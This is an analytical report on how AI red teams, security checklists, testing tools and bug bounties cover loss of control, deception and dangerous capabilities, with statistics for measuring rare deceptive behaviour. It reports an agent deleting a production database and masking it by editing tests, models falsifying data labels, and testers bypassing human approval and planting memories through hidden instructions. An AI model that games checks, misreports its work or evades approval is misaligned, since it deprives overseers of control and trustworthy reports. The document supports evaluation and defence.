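The grades for loss of control are generous, since only "agent escape" loosely suggests that people might be unable to stop the agent. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of agent failures gets the same grade for its entry on agent misalignment.

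These checklists omit dangerous capabilities, which is defensible for a company that builds a booking assistant on someone else's model, because the company did not train the model and has little influence over its knowledge. A model developer that used one of these checklists as its whole test plan would miss the risk.

OWASP (2025) also publishes a red-teaming guide, with checklists for four stages of testing. The last stage covers the running system, including people and agents. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that OWASP wants testers to consider the affected user's perspective as well as the attacker's. According to CISO2CISO, the guide sorts risks into three groups: security, privacy and robustness; toxicity and harmful interaction; and bias and misinformation. This is broader than product security, since a chatbot can insult or mislead someone without an attacker. But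 the last two groups mostly concern what a model says, so an agent that deletes someone's mail without telling them would fit, at best, under robustness.

In 2024, the security company Trend Micro divided "rogue AI" into malicious, subverted and accidental cases. Accidental cases result from human error or the limits of the technology. The company later observed that accidental risk often comes from a weakness that is neither an OWASP vulnerability nor an attack technique in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. OWASP's agent list, published in 2025, partly fills this gap.

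### Excessive agency

OWASP's entry on excessive agency covers damaging actions that follow from a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whether or not an attacker is involved. The triggers it lists include prompt injection, a harmless but badly written prompt, and "a poorly-performing model".

However, the entry places the fault in the application. The root causes it lists are excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy, all of which depend on what developers give the agent. For example, a developer might want an agent to read documents but install an extension that can also delete them. OWASP recommends removing functions the agent doesn't need, restricting its permissions and having a person approve high-impact actions. It also recommends that the receiving system, such as a mail server, decide whether to allow an action, rather than relying on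 the model's judgement.

That last measure would probably have saved Summer Yue's email, because a mail server that required her approval would not have depended on the agent's memory.

All of these are controls on access. A team could put them all in place without learning how often the agent tries to exceed its authority. That may not matter much for an assistant that can only read mail. It matters more for a coding agent that has to change a live database to do its job, because the team cannot remove the dangerous permission.

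Excessive agency has become a more prominent entry in OWASP's list of LLM risks as companies deploy more agents. OWASP first published the list in 2023. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the 2025 edition dropped model theft and added two entries, one on leaks of an application's hidden instructions and one on the databases that many applications retrieve text from. The 2026 edition kept all ten categories but reordered eight, moving excessive agency from sixth place to third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information.

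The ranking method changed too. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP's project leaders had previously relied on practitioners' judgement. In 2026 they also collected 7,714 incident records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote still determined three-quarters of the ranking, and the incidents determined the rest. The two sources sometimes gave different results. Misinformation, for example, ranked low in the vote but appeared often in the records.

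Using incident records should help identify risks that security people overlook, though perhaps not by much. Some of the records came from public vulnerability databases, which mainly list flaws that attackers could exploit, so an agent's unprovoked mistake is less likely to appear there. OWASP also used a database of AI harms, which may partly correct for this.

The project leaders' main advice in 2026 is to assume that someone will fool the model and to design the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks. This advice also works for accidents. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees in principle but worries that companies will respond by adding more and more approval steps. He told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it anew on every run. Tight limits could also prevent an AI system from finding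 and repairing its own security gaps. The unpredictability of agents is a good reason to monitor what they do as well as what they can access. The argument about self-repair is less persuasive for an agent that has already shown it can't be trusted with a delete command.

### Rogue agents

"Rogue Agents", the tenth entry on OWASP's agent list, comes closest to naming both loss of control and deception. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe it as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and give the "Replit meltdown" as their example.

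Promptfoo's *AI Safety vs AI Security in LLM Applications* describes a 2025 incident, based on public posts by Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database without anyone having attacked the agent. The database included 1,200 executive billing records. The agent then generated artificial data and modified test scripts, which masked the deletion. Replit apologised and said that the data was recoverable.

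The case is less clear as an example of deception. Promptfoo also describes the event as a chain of separate agents, in which one wrote the database query, another ran it and a third produced the replacement data. On that account, each agent did its job correctly, and the apparent cover-up resulted from their combined actions. It would count as deception only if one of the agents was trying to hide the loss.

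Sources disagree about whether an agent must be compromised to count as rogue. *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from the security vendor Snyk, defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* uses "compromised or misaligned". PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* says that an outside attack can start the problem but that the agent's later behaviour defines it, and includes "scheming", in which an agent appears to comply while pursuing a hidden objective. Zealynx reads the OWASP entry most broadly, as covering misalignment in general, including agents that close support tickets by hiding errors.

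Snyk's own example shows how much the definition leaves unclear. An imaginary agent called Indexer maintains a company's search index. It reads in a planted memo that popular documents are the most valuable, and gradually adopts this as its purpose. Since few people open security advisories, Indexer ranks them low, and staff can no longer find them. Investigators later find no malicious code and no broken rule. An attacker planted the memo, but an innocent memo with the same claim could cause the same drift.

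Snyk also compares rogue agents to a 2012 failure at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software update reactivated old code. No attacker was involved. Snyk concludes that ordinary security is about who has permission to act, while rogue-agent risk raises the question "is this agent still being the thing we authorized?" To answer it, Snyk suggests giving each agent a machine-readable statement of what it should read, do and produce, which other software would enforce. It acknowledges that this practice is still emerging.

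OWASP's description of the entry does not require an attacker. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that product-security framing excludes misalignment and concealment by definition. Another security framework has broadened similarly. In 2024, David Campbell, a security manager at the AI data company Scale AI, introduced a risk matrix that rated situations by the user's intent and the system's responsibility. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Matrix* (Campbell and Siegel, 2025) added the model's agency as a third dimension, on the grounds that "emergent deception and strategic adaptation are plausible".

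### The tests behind the names

A broad checklist entry can still lead to narrow tests. In Promptfoo's guide to the agent list, the full description of rogue agents includes misaligned ones, but the summary at the top mentions only "compromised agents". All three example scenarios sound like attacks: impersonating an agent that approves payments or other steps, routing fraudulent transactions, and flooding a system with agents. The guide assigns four plugins to the entry.

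| Plugin for "Rogue Agents" | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Excessive agency | Whether the model claims to do things it cannot do |
| Goal misalignment | Whether the model recognises that a measurable target may differ from the real aim |
| Hijacking | Whether someone can divert the agent to unauthorised or off-topic uses |
| Role-based access control | Whether the agent respects the access rights of different users |

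The first plugin has the same name as OWASP's entry on excessive agency but mostly tests something else. According to Promptfoo's *Excessive Agency Plugin*, the plugin prompts a text-based model to do things it cannot do, such as making a phone call or picking up an object, and checks whether the model pretends to have done them. One grading criterion, whether the agent uses only allowed and necessary tools, is closer to OWASP's meaning. IBM's red-teaming tool uses the label differently again, classifying jailbreaks under both prompt injection and excessive agency. Two companies could therefore both report a pass on "excessive agency" after testing different things, without either having tested whether an agent deletes files it should have left alone.

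Promptfoo's goal-misalignment plugin tests the advice a model gives. A user might ask how to raise a particular metric, and the grader looks for signs that the model understands the trade-offs. It fails an answer only if the suggested tactics would clearly compromise the true goal. A model could pass by explaining why people shouldn't game metrics, and still game one when its own task got difficult.

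None of the four plugins recreates the situation of Replit's agent, which had destroyed data and could hide what it had done. An agent could pass all four and still behave as Replit's did. The test report would then include a reassuring line about rogue agents, which is arguably worse than leaving the subject out, because a manager who notices a gap can ask about it.

Promptfoo's "verifier sabotage" test comes much closer, but it belongs to a separate collection for coding agents. Promptfoo's *Coding Agent Plugins* explains that the agent has to fix the code without deleting, skipping or weakening the tests that check it. If an agent alters a test unprompted so that broken code passes, it is deceiving its graders.

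Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Coding Agents* recommends judging test results by changed files, command records and digital fingerprints that reveal tampering, which are much better evidence than the agent's own account of its work. The guide's starter collection of five tests includes verifier sabotage, along with a test for reading files outside the agent's workspace. Promptfoo's security tool can therefore test for a form of deception, but a company that selects only "Rogue Agents" will not run the sabotage test.

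The setup of a verifier sabotage test determines whether it measures propensity, meaning what the agent tends to do unprompted. If the prompt encourages the agent to cheat, the test measures only whether the agent resists bad instructions. To measure propensity, the tester needs an ordinary bug report and a bug that is hard to fix honestly.

For dangerous capabilities, Promptfoo has plugins that try to get the model to produce forbidden content about chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime and explosives. These plugins test safeguards, so a pass does not show whether the model could have helped with such tasks. All of these plugin descriptions count as "named" on the coverage scale because they show that a test exists, not that anyone has run it.

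Some tools cannot test an agent's actions on their own. The Cloud Security Alliance assessed PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming framework, for use on agents. PyRIT can hold long conversations with a model, draw prompts from datasets and score the answers. It does not run agents or their tools itself, or check whether the surrounding system enforces its limits. A tester could use it to ask a model whether it would delete mail without approval, but would need other software to find out whether an agent actually does so or whether a stop command works in time.

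The way the industry separates safety from security may explain some of these gaps. A Promptfoo article classes a model saying something harmful as a safety problem, and an attacker making a model do something harmful as a security problem. An agent that does something harmful on its own fits neither description. The article's longer definition of safety includes harmful "behaviors", which would cover such an agent, but Promptfoo assigns safety to machine-learning engineers, ethics committees and content teams. A security team that follows this division could reasonably assume that Replit's agent was another team's responsibility.

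A better entry does not seem especially difficult to write. The Alan Turing Institute's *Agent Goal Misalignment Testing* describes how to find agents that achieve a stated target while violating its intent, or that develop harmful sub-goals. In one example, testers check whether an agent that plans routes for a ride-sharing service keeps passengers safe and comfortable or improves its metrics through risky driving.

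A Promptfoo user could test an email agent by writing a custom policy that it must never delete mail without approval. But the custom-policy plugin generates adversarial prompts, so the test would mostly show whether someone can talk the agent into breaking the rule. To find out whether the agent breaks it unprovoked, the user would have to write a long series of ordinary requests by hand.

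## What product red teams have tested and reported

The claim that security teams omit loss of control, deception and dangerous capabilities has to be checked against the tests they ran, because a checklist or testing tool only shows what a team could test. A few teams have published enough detail to do this.

### Microsoft's first 80 operations

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, Bullwinkel and colleagues report. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. So about three-quarters of the products were software around a model.

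This mix affects what the team was likely to find. The damage a plugin can do depends on what it connects to, so testers have good reason to concentrate on the connections. A model's knowledge of pathogens is the same no matter which plugin calls it, and a tester would normally measure it before anyone builds the plugin.

The figures start in 2021, when the team worked mainly on application security. After Microsoft began releasing AI assistants, starting with Bing Chat in February 2023, the team increasingly looked for safety problems, which it defines as illegal or harmful content. Security work therefore did not displace all other testing at Microsoft, but the testing that grew was about the content models produce, which is a very different risk from loss of control.

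Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five operations in detail.

| Case study | Person the testers imitated | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Image jailbreak | A hostile user | Whether a model that reads images helps with illegal activities when the picture contains the request |
| Automated scam | A scammer | Whether a language model with a voice could talk people into risky behaviour |
| User in distress | A distressed user | How a chatbot responds to someone who, for example, mentions self-harm |
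| Gender bias | An ordinary user | Whether an image generator falls back on stereotypes when the prompt doesn't give anyone's gender |
| Video processing | A hostile user | Whether an uploaded video can open a way into internal systems |

In the image test, the model usually refused typed requests but often complied when the testers laid the same kind of instruction over a picture. For the scam, they told a language model that nobody would be harmed, gave it a list of persuasion tactics and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The result was a scammer that could hold a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues call it a proof of concept and give no figure for how many people it would fool. The video flaw was a conventional software problem, caused by an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video tool.

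Two of the five people the testers imitated meant no harm, so the team does test for failures that need no attacker. But those failures are in the text or images the model produces. None of the five cases involves a model taking an action nobody asked for.

The team decides what to test partly by what a model can do. A small model that cannot read an encoded message does not need testing with encoded attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to weapons, saying that a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of biology or chemistry may not need a test for that risk. This saves effort, but a product team that skips the test is relying on the developer to have measured what the model knows, and the developer may not have done so.

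The paper describes a persuasion test and its outcome, so it narrowly reaches the top level of the coverage scale for that risk. Weapons knowledge is rated "named" because the paper mentions it as a risk. Deception and self-replication get the same rating because the paper lists how to probe for them as an open question. That was a fair description of the field in January 2025, and it suggests that the team had noticed these risks but lacked a method for testing them.

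### A year of testing agents

Microsoft's team has since concentrated on agents. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) says the team drew its first list of agent failures partly from red teaming the company's own agents. When Microsoft revised the list in June 2026, it also reported which attacks had worked in the past year's tests. It described their frequency in words such as "very high" but gave no counts.

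Testers succeeded most consistently at bypassing human approval. They wore people down with repeated requests and split harmful actions into steps so small that none seemed to need review. Some agents decide case by case whether to ask for approval, and testers manipulated that decision. In several engagements, a single outside input led to stolen data or access to other systems, with no human action after the agent started.

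Hidden instructions in outside material were still the most reliable way to compromise the agents. Testers often used them to plant a false memory, which needs to succeed only once because the agent carries the memory into later sessions. Material planted early in a session could also bias what the agent did much later in that session. Detecting this requires monitoring behaviour across the whole session, which most of the systems did not do.

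All of these are attacks, but some of the remedies would also work against a dishonest agent. Microsoft recommends that fixed rules, rather than the model, decide when to ask for approval. It also recommends that the approval message be generated from the commands the agent is about to run, because an agent's own description can make a dangerous action sound routine. This would help protect users from an agent that misdescribes its plans for any reason, though the team reports no test of an agent that did so unprompted.

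Microsoft says that the year's findings confirmed some of its 2025 predictions and falsified others, but the announcement does not identify which. The 2025 list included misaligned agents and agents that take drastic steps without an attack, so readers cannot tell whether the team looked for these and found none, or didn't look. A table of the result for each prediction would resolve this, which is important for assessing the claim about omission.

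### Whether red teams look at the wrong level

Majumdar and colleagues think that AI red teaming focuses too much on flaws in individual models. Failures, they say, often come from decisions made long before anyone could use the system. They would start red teaming when a company first has the idea, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. They would continue through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance, and finish with retirement, when old logs may still hold private information and users may carry outdated assumptions over to the replacement. They want a team to ask "What did we do, or not do, that could lead to failure" in real conditions.

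Product testers reasonably argue that realistic harms should come first. Bullwinkel and colleagues would start from a plausible harm and then test the whole system. In one operation, they used prompts in a language with little training data to discover a system's internal functions, hid an instruction that made the system write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. Testing the model alone would not have found this attack. They also cite research that found attackers had gotten phishing websites past an AI filter with simple tricks, such as cropping or stretching a logo.

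Majumdar and colleagues partly agree with the Microsoft paper, which they cite in support of their complaint that testers neglect the system around the model. They disagree with it more about timing and responsibility. Microsoft's red team identifies risks in products, and the product teams have to fix them. Majumdar and colleagues say that testing something already built misses the point of red teaming. They also say that red teaming becomes a performance unless organisations track each finding until somebody has fixed it and checked that the fix caused no new problem.

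Prioritising realistic harms is a good rule for a company that sells, for example, a tool for summarising patient records. Using it as the only rule is riskier, because people tend to judge what is realistic by what has already happened. A harm with no known incidents, such as a model copying itself to another server, would stay at the bottom of the list until one occurred.

Majumdar and colleagues' recommendations would address some of these risks better. They recommend monitoring deployed systems for behaviour that drifts over time, which can happen without an attacker. They also want threat models to cover behaviour that emerges when several agents interact, but they describe the task as working out how adversaries might exploit that behaviour. They want AI red teams to adopt more cybersecurity practices, while admitting that those practices may not transfer well to systems that behave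 differently from one run to the next.

Testing systems instead of models would not automatically help with deception either. A tendency to mislead people is partly a property of the model and might show up in many products. The harm it does depends on the product, since a false report from a coding agent does more damage than one from a film guide. Testing only the model or only the product would therefore miss part of the problem.

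### The joint testing exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes similar tests of agents by public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The main aim was to learn how to test agents, so the problems in running the tests matter more than the scores.

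To test for fraud and leaks, the testers gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The models used simulated tools that returned realistic results without taking any real action. In some tasks, a malicious user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send away data or money.

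The leak tests also included harmless requests that were easy to mishandle. A user might ask the agent to post the tweets in a file, one of which contains a password, or to send a document to someone who shares a name with several other people. The agent passed if it asked for clarification or did the job without causing harm. These tasks involve no attacker and resemble the ambiguous requests that an overreach test of an email agent would use, although the exercise was about conventional security risks.

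The larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller model averaged about 23%. In an earlier exercise with chatbots, the best results reached about 99%, though the models and tasks were different.

These pass rates are hard to interpret. The testers recorded a fail when a model refused a harmless request or couldn't work the tools, which happened in about 30% of harmless tasks in English. A model could also pass because it was incompetent. When users meant no harm, both models did better in Farsi than in English, including when the material contained a hidden attack. The Canadian testers suspect that the models were worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and they expect safety to decline as the models' Farsi improves.

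The testers also checked whether each agent's reasoning, actions and final answer agreed. An agent that carried out a harmful task and then said it had refused would fail this check. In the worst combination of model and language, 84% of runs were consistent, so up to 16% contained a mismatch. This check was the closest the exercise came to testing for deception, but a mismatch can also come from confusion, and the figure does not separate false statements about the work from plans the agent failed to carry out.

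Some agents noticed that the situation was artificial. One, asked to invent an identity and apply for a US Social Security number, did so and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly". The testers counted at least two such cases in English for the larger model and five for the smaller one. These cases are few, but they make it harder to know what the same models would do with real tools.

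The cybersecurity tests measured a dangerous capability directly. Two openly released models tried to solve hacking puzzles by finding a piece of text hidden in each one. The easier set, Intercode, had 79 puzzles, and Cybench had 40 professional-level ones. Each model had ten attempts per puzzle. The better model solved more than half of Intercode with a fairly small allowance of text to read and write, but both models barely reached 5% on Cybench with a similar allowance. Doubling the full allowance made almost no difference. Seah and colleagues warn against generalising from these two models to larger ones.

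They also found faults in the tests. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a technical fault in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Broken puzzles in a capability test make a model look safer than it is, which is a worse error than making it look more dangerous.

The two parts of the exercise produced very different figures for invented information. In the fraud and leak tests, human graders found none in at least 89% of outputs. In the cybersecurity tests, an automated scan found false, misleading or unjustified information in 66% of one model's runs and 76% of the other's. Both sets of figures may be right, because the models, tasks and definitions all differed. Readers of a company report would learn little from either set without its definition.

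| Source | Loss of control | Deception | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Named: self-replication | Named | Tested with results published: persuasion |
| Microsoft, June 2026 | Named: agents acting without approval | Absent | Absent |
| Seah and colleagues | Absent: the closest tests use ambiguous requests | Absent: the closest test is for consistency | Tested with results published: hacking |

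Microsoft's 2026 grade for loss of control is debatable. Its testers got agents to act without approval, which is part of the definition, but the announcement does not cover whether anyone could then stop the agents. The fraud tests do not count towards deception, even when an agent wrote a phishing email, because the agent was following instructions from a user or hidden instructions.

These documents support a limited version of the claim about omission. Product teams have published little on deception and loss of control, but they have not ignored dangerous capabilities, at least where these overlap with crimes that security people already know, such as scams and hacking.

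### How testers score a finding

According to SC Media, Microsoft's red team finds it harder to judge how serious harmful content is than to judge ordinary security flaws, because people disagree about what is harmful and testers often cannot explain why a particular prompt produced the content.

For ordinary flaws, companies commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 has an explicit formula. Four inputs describe how easy an attack is: where the attacker can attack from, how complex the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to do something. Three more describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. An eighth, called scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. If it doesn't, the calculation is:

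Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

Score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

Suppose a stranger sends an email with hidden text that makes the user's assistant forward private mail to the stranger when the user asks for a summary. The stranger can attack over the internet (0.85), the attack is simple (0.77), and it needs no account on the system (0.85), but the user has to ask for the summary (0.62). These values give an exploitability score of about 2.84. The loss of confidentiality is high (0.56) and the other two kinds of damage are zero, so the impact score is about 3.60. The total is 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5, a "medium" rating.

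Small judgements change this score. If the assistant summarises mail automatically, the attack no longer needs the user to do anything, and the score rises to 7.5, or "high". If the injection works only some of the time, a tester might call the attack complex, which lowers the original score to 5.3. But testers can at least argue about these choices, because each input describes a relevant feature of the attack.

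Suppose a coding agent skips some of its checks in 1% of runs and tells the user that everything passed. Nobody has attacked it or asked it to lie.

| Input | Hidden instruction in an email | False report in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network (0.85) | No value: there is no attacker to locate |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | No value: there is no attack |
| Privileges required | None (0.85) | No value: "none" describes an attacker without an account |
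| User interaction | Required (0.62) | No value: the input concerns the help an attacker needs |
| Confidentiality | High (0.56) | None (0) |
| Integrity | None (0) | Low (0.22) or high (0.56), depending on how much the user relies on the report |
| Availability | None (0) | None (0) |

None of the four exploitability inputs has a meaningful value for the false report, so a tester who filled in the form anyway could get very different scores. Treating the report as a simple network attack that needs no account and no help from the user, with high damage to integrity, gives 7.5. Treating it as a complex local attack that needs an account and the user's help, with low damage to integrity, gives 2.2. Neither set of answers is more correct. The form also has no field for how often the agent lies, so the score would be the same whether it lied in 1% of runs or 90%.

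CVSS is meant to rate vulnerabilities, so it would be unfair to call this a defect. Leaving out frequency makes some sense for attacks, since an attacker whose method works once in a hundred tries can often repeat it a hundred times. But frequency is central for the coding agent. If it does 10,000 jobs a month, the company can expect about 100 false reports. CVSS 4.0 replaced the formula with a lookup table and lets raters record a risk of physical injury, but a rating still starts with someone exploiting a flaw.

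Failure mode and effects analysis, one of the older methods from safety engineering, suits the coding agent better. Engineers using it commonly rate a failure by its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. The frequency rating would account for the 1%, and the detection rating would account for the worst feature of the case, which is that the report where the user would normally look for a problem hides it. The ratings are rough and people will argue about them, but a company that sorts its repairs only by CVSS score has no obvious place in the queue for this finding and could easily leave it out.

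### What bug bounties pay for

Companies also get test results from outsiders. A public contest can attract far more attackers than any company could hire. The 2025 competition that produced more than 60,000 successful exploits drew about 1.8 million attempts. But contestants are all trying to break guardrails, so they are unlikely to discover what an agent does when no one is attacking it.

Bug bounties could uncover more faults, since anyone who uses a product might find one. What people report depends partly on which faults qualify for a reward.

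OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March 2026, alongside its existing security bounty, for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. The programme pays for reports of hidden instructions that hijack a user's agent, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. It also covers agents that perform "some potentially harmful action" outside the other categories, if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. OpenAI does not mention an attacker in that entry, so an agent that empties a mailbox by mistake could qualify.

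SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's bounty excludes prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment issues, although Google encourages people to report them. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists harmful actions caused by prompt injection among the issues Google pays most for. Both can be true if Google excludes injections that only change a model's text output and rewards those that cause harmful actions.

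Anthropic splits its rewards differently, with a security bounty and separate programmes for jailbreaks. Under its rules, the security bounty pays nothing for a report without enough detail to reproduce the problem. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many topics, if it could be used to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The forum essay puts the top reward in a later programme at $35,000.

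OpenAI has run similar contests for biology. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited experienced researchers to find one prompt that would get OpenAI's agent to answer all ten questions. The essay describes a later version with five questions and a $25,000 reward.

The other top reward amounts come from news reports by DIGIT (OpenAI's security bounty), SecurityWeek (OpenAI's safety bounty) and Infosecurity Magazine (Google's bounty, in *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*).

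| Programme | Pays for | Excludes | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security vulnerabilities | Safety problems that are not vulnerabilities | $100,000 |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, other harmful agent actions, leaks of company secrets, account abuse | Jailbreaks | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology | A jailbreak that works on every question in a set | Other models and other topics | $25,000 |
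| Google, AI products | Harmful actions, data leaks, theft of a model | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, alignment issues | $30,000 with bonuses |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | New techniques that unlock a range of harmful biology answers | Narrow jailbreaks | $35,000 |

None of these programmes lists a reward for finding deception. They pay fairly generous rewards for work on dangerous capabilities, but only for safeguard tests, in which a researcher defeats the protections around knowledge the model may have. Loss of control falls under OpenAI's entry for harmful agent actions, which is in the programme with the lowest top reward. A skilled researcher choosing by money alone would look for other problems, though large rewards for security flaws may reflect how much damage a stolen database can do.

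Under OpenAI's rules, a researcher would have difficulty getting a submission accepted about the coding agent that lies in 1% of runs. The 50% requirement applies only to prompt injection, so it would not exclude the submission. But according to the forum essay, OpenAI generally wants problems that researchers can reproduce consistently. It accepts less reliable ones if the impact is high and the researcher can prove that the result was not due to chance. A researcher would need about 100 runs on average to see one false report, and several hundred to make a convincing case. If OpenAI decided that a false report was not an "action", the researcher would also have to suggest specific steps that would fix it. A tendency to misreport might need more training rather than a specific fix like adding a missing permission check.

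The essay argues that a 50% requirement is far too high, because a terrorist group needs a jailbreak to work only once. It also argues that companies should pay for reports of harmful scheming, such as a model blackmailing its user. It reports that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six findings and that recent rewards averaged $250, the minimum. This could mean that the products were already robust, which the essay considers most likely, that few people knew about the programme, or that OpenAI was reluctant to pay.

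Lower thresholds would bring in more reports of rare failures, but many more that nobody can confirm. Paying for reports of scheming would also give a researcher a reason to build a scenario that pushes the model towards blackmail, and the company would then have to work out how much of the behaviour the researcher caused. A report from a customer who was only trying to get code fixed would be better evidence of what the model tends to do, especially if it included a full record of the session.

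## Why testing for deception differs from testing for vulnerabilities

Bug bounties and severity scores are a poor fit for a coding agent that falsely reports success in 1% of runs. To assess it, testers have to give it ordinary work many times, count the false reports, and use that count to estimate how often it makes them in the runs they didn't see.

### One working attack or a rate

A vulnerability test succeeds as soon as the testers find one attack that works. If a hidden instruction makes an email assistant forward private mail, the flaw exists even if 99 earlier attempts failed. A propensity test for deception estimates how often a model misleads people when nobody has told it to. One false report proves that the model can mislead people, but a company also needs to know whether to expect one such report a day or one a year.

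| Part of the test | Vulnerability test | Propensity test for deception |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can an attacker make the system fail? | How often does the model mislead people unprompted? |
| Bad intent | The tester supplies it | The tester must not supply it |
| Positive result | One working attack | A number of events in a known number of runs |
| Clean result | These attackers failed | The rate in these situations is probably below some limit |
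| After a fix | Repeat the attack and variants of it | Measure the rate again in new situations |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a jailbreak score that suits vulnerability testing. The model passes only if it withstands all n of an attacker's attempts, which is fair when the attacker can keep trying. The same rule would be a poor measure of honesty, because any model that ever lies would fail given enough trials.

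A test doesn't measure a model's propensity for misconduct if the prompt encourages that misconduct, as with Promptfoo's verifier-sabotage test. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for scheming, measures propensity by whether agents scheme voluntarily, and capability by whether they succeed with guidance from the testers.

Pressure is harder to classify than an instruction. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI labels its test environments by whether they contain a "nudge", a goal that the prompt strongly pushes the model to pursue. One environment with a nudge tests whether an agent will falsify logs to avoid penalties. Another, which has no nudge, gives the agent an impossible programming task and checks whether it claims to have finished. This is closer to the coding agent's situation. Some pressure is realistic, since customers also have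 deadlines, but a deception rate is hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one event is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| True rate | Chance of seeing it in 100 runs | In 300 runs | In 1,000 runs |
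|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.17% | 16% | 40% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 26% | 63% |

A hundred runs would probably reveal an agent that lies 1% of the time, but they would have about a 90% chance of missing one that lies once in a thousand runs.

The same formula also limits how high the rate could be when testers see no false reports. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which n clean runs in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean up to 300 false reports a month for an agent that does 10,000 jobs a month.

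OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). If Apollo had stopped at 100 runs, it would most likely have seen no falsification. A hundred runs were enough to detect it in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified labels in 36 of them.

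Apollo also ran 20,000 controls in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare. Astra falsified no labels in these runs, which puts the upper bound on its falsification rate at about 0.015%, less than a tenth of the 0.17% rate without the explanation. The 0.17% rate therefore applies to one version of one task, and a different prompt could produce a much lower rate or, presumably, a much higher one.

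Detecting rare events also requires a very accurate grader. Suppose a model deceives people in 0.1% of runs and an automated grader wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. In 10,000 runs, the grader would flag about 100 honest runs and at most 10 deceptive ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research. A language model acting as judge flagged a small share of runs, and human reviewers who checked a subset found only false alarms (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

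### Why runs are often not independent

Testers commonly run the same scenario several times. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, an AISI study, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) ran each of 100 scenarios five times. That makes 500 runs, but the five runs of each scenario share the same prompt, tools and temptations.

If all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, 500 runs would carry no more information than 100. A clean result would then give an upper bound of 3%, compared with 0.6% for 500 independent runs. Runs of the same scenario are usually only partly correlated, so statisticians estimate the effective number of runs as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where n is the total number of runs, m is the number per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With five runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, 500 runs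 carry about as much information as 167 independent ones.

Repeating a test also cannot reveal a failure that occurs only in untested situations. A model that lies in 1% of runs on average might lie 1% of the time in every situation, or every time in one situation out of a hundred. Three hundred runs of a single scenario would almost certainly expose the first model but have a 99% chance of missing the second, so it is usually better to add scenarios than repeats.

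AISI uses a version of Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the user and simulates the results of the tested model's actions. Petri can return to an earlier point in a conversation and try another approach, so one run may contain several attempts. In the sabotage study, Souly and colleagues therefore counted outcomes in three ways: in the last attempt, in any attempt, and averaged over all attempts. Readers could easily misjudge a figure if they don't know which count it uses.

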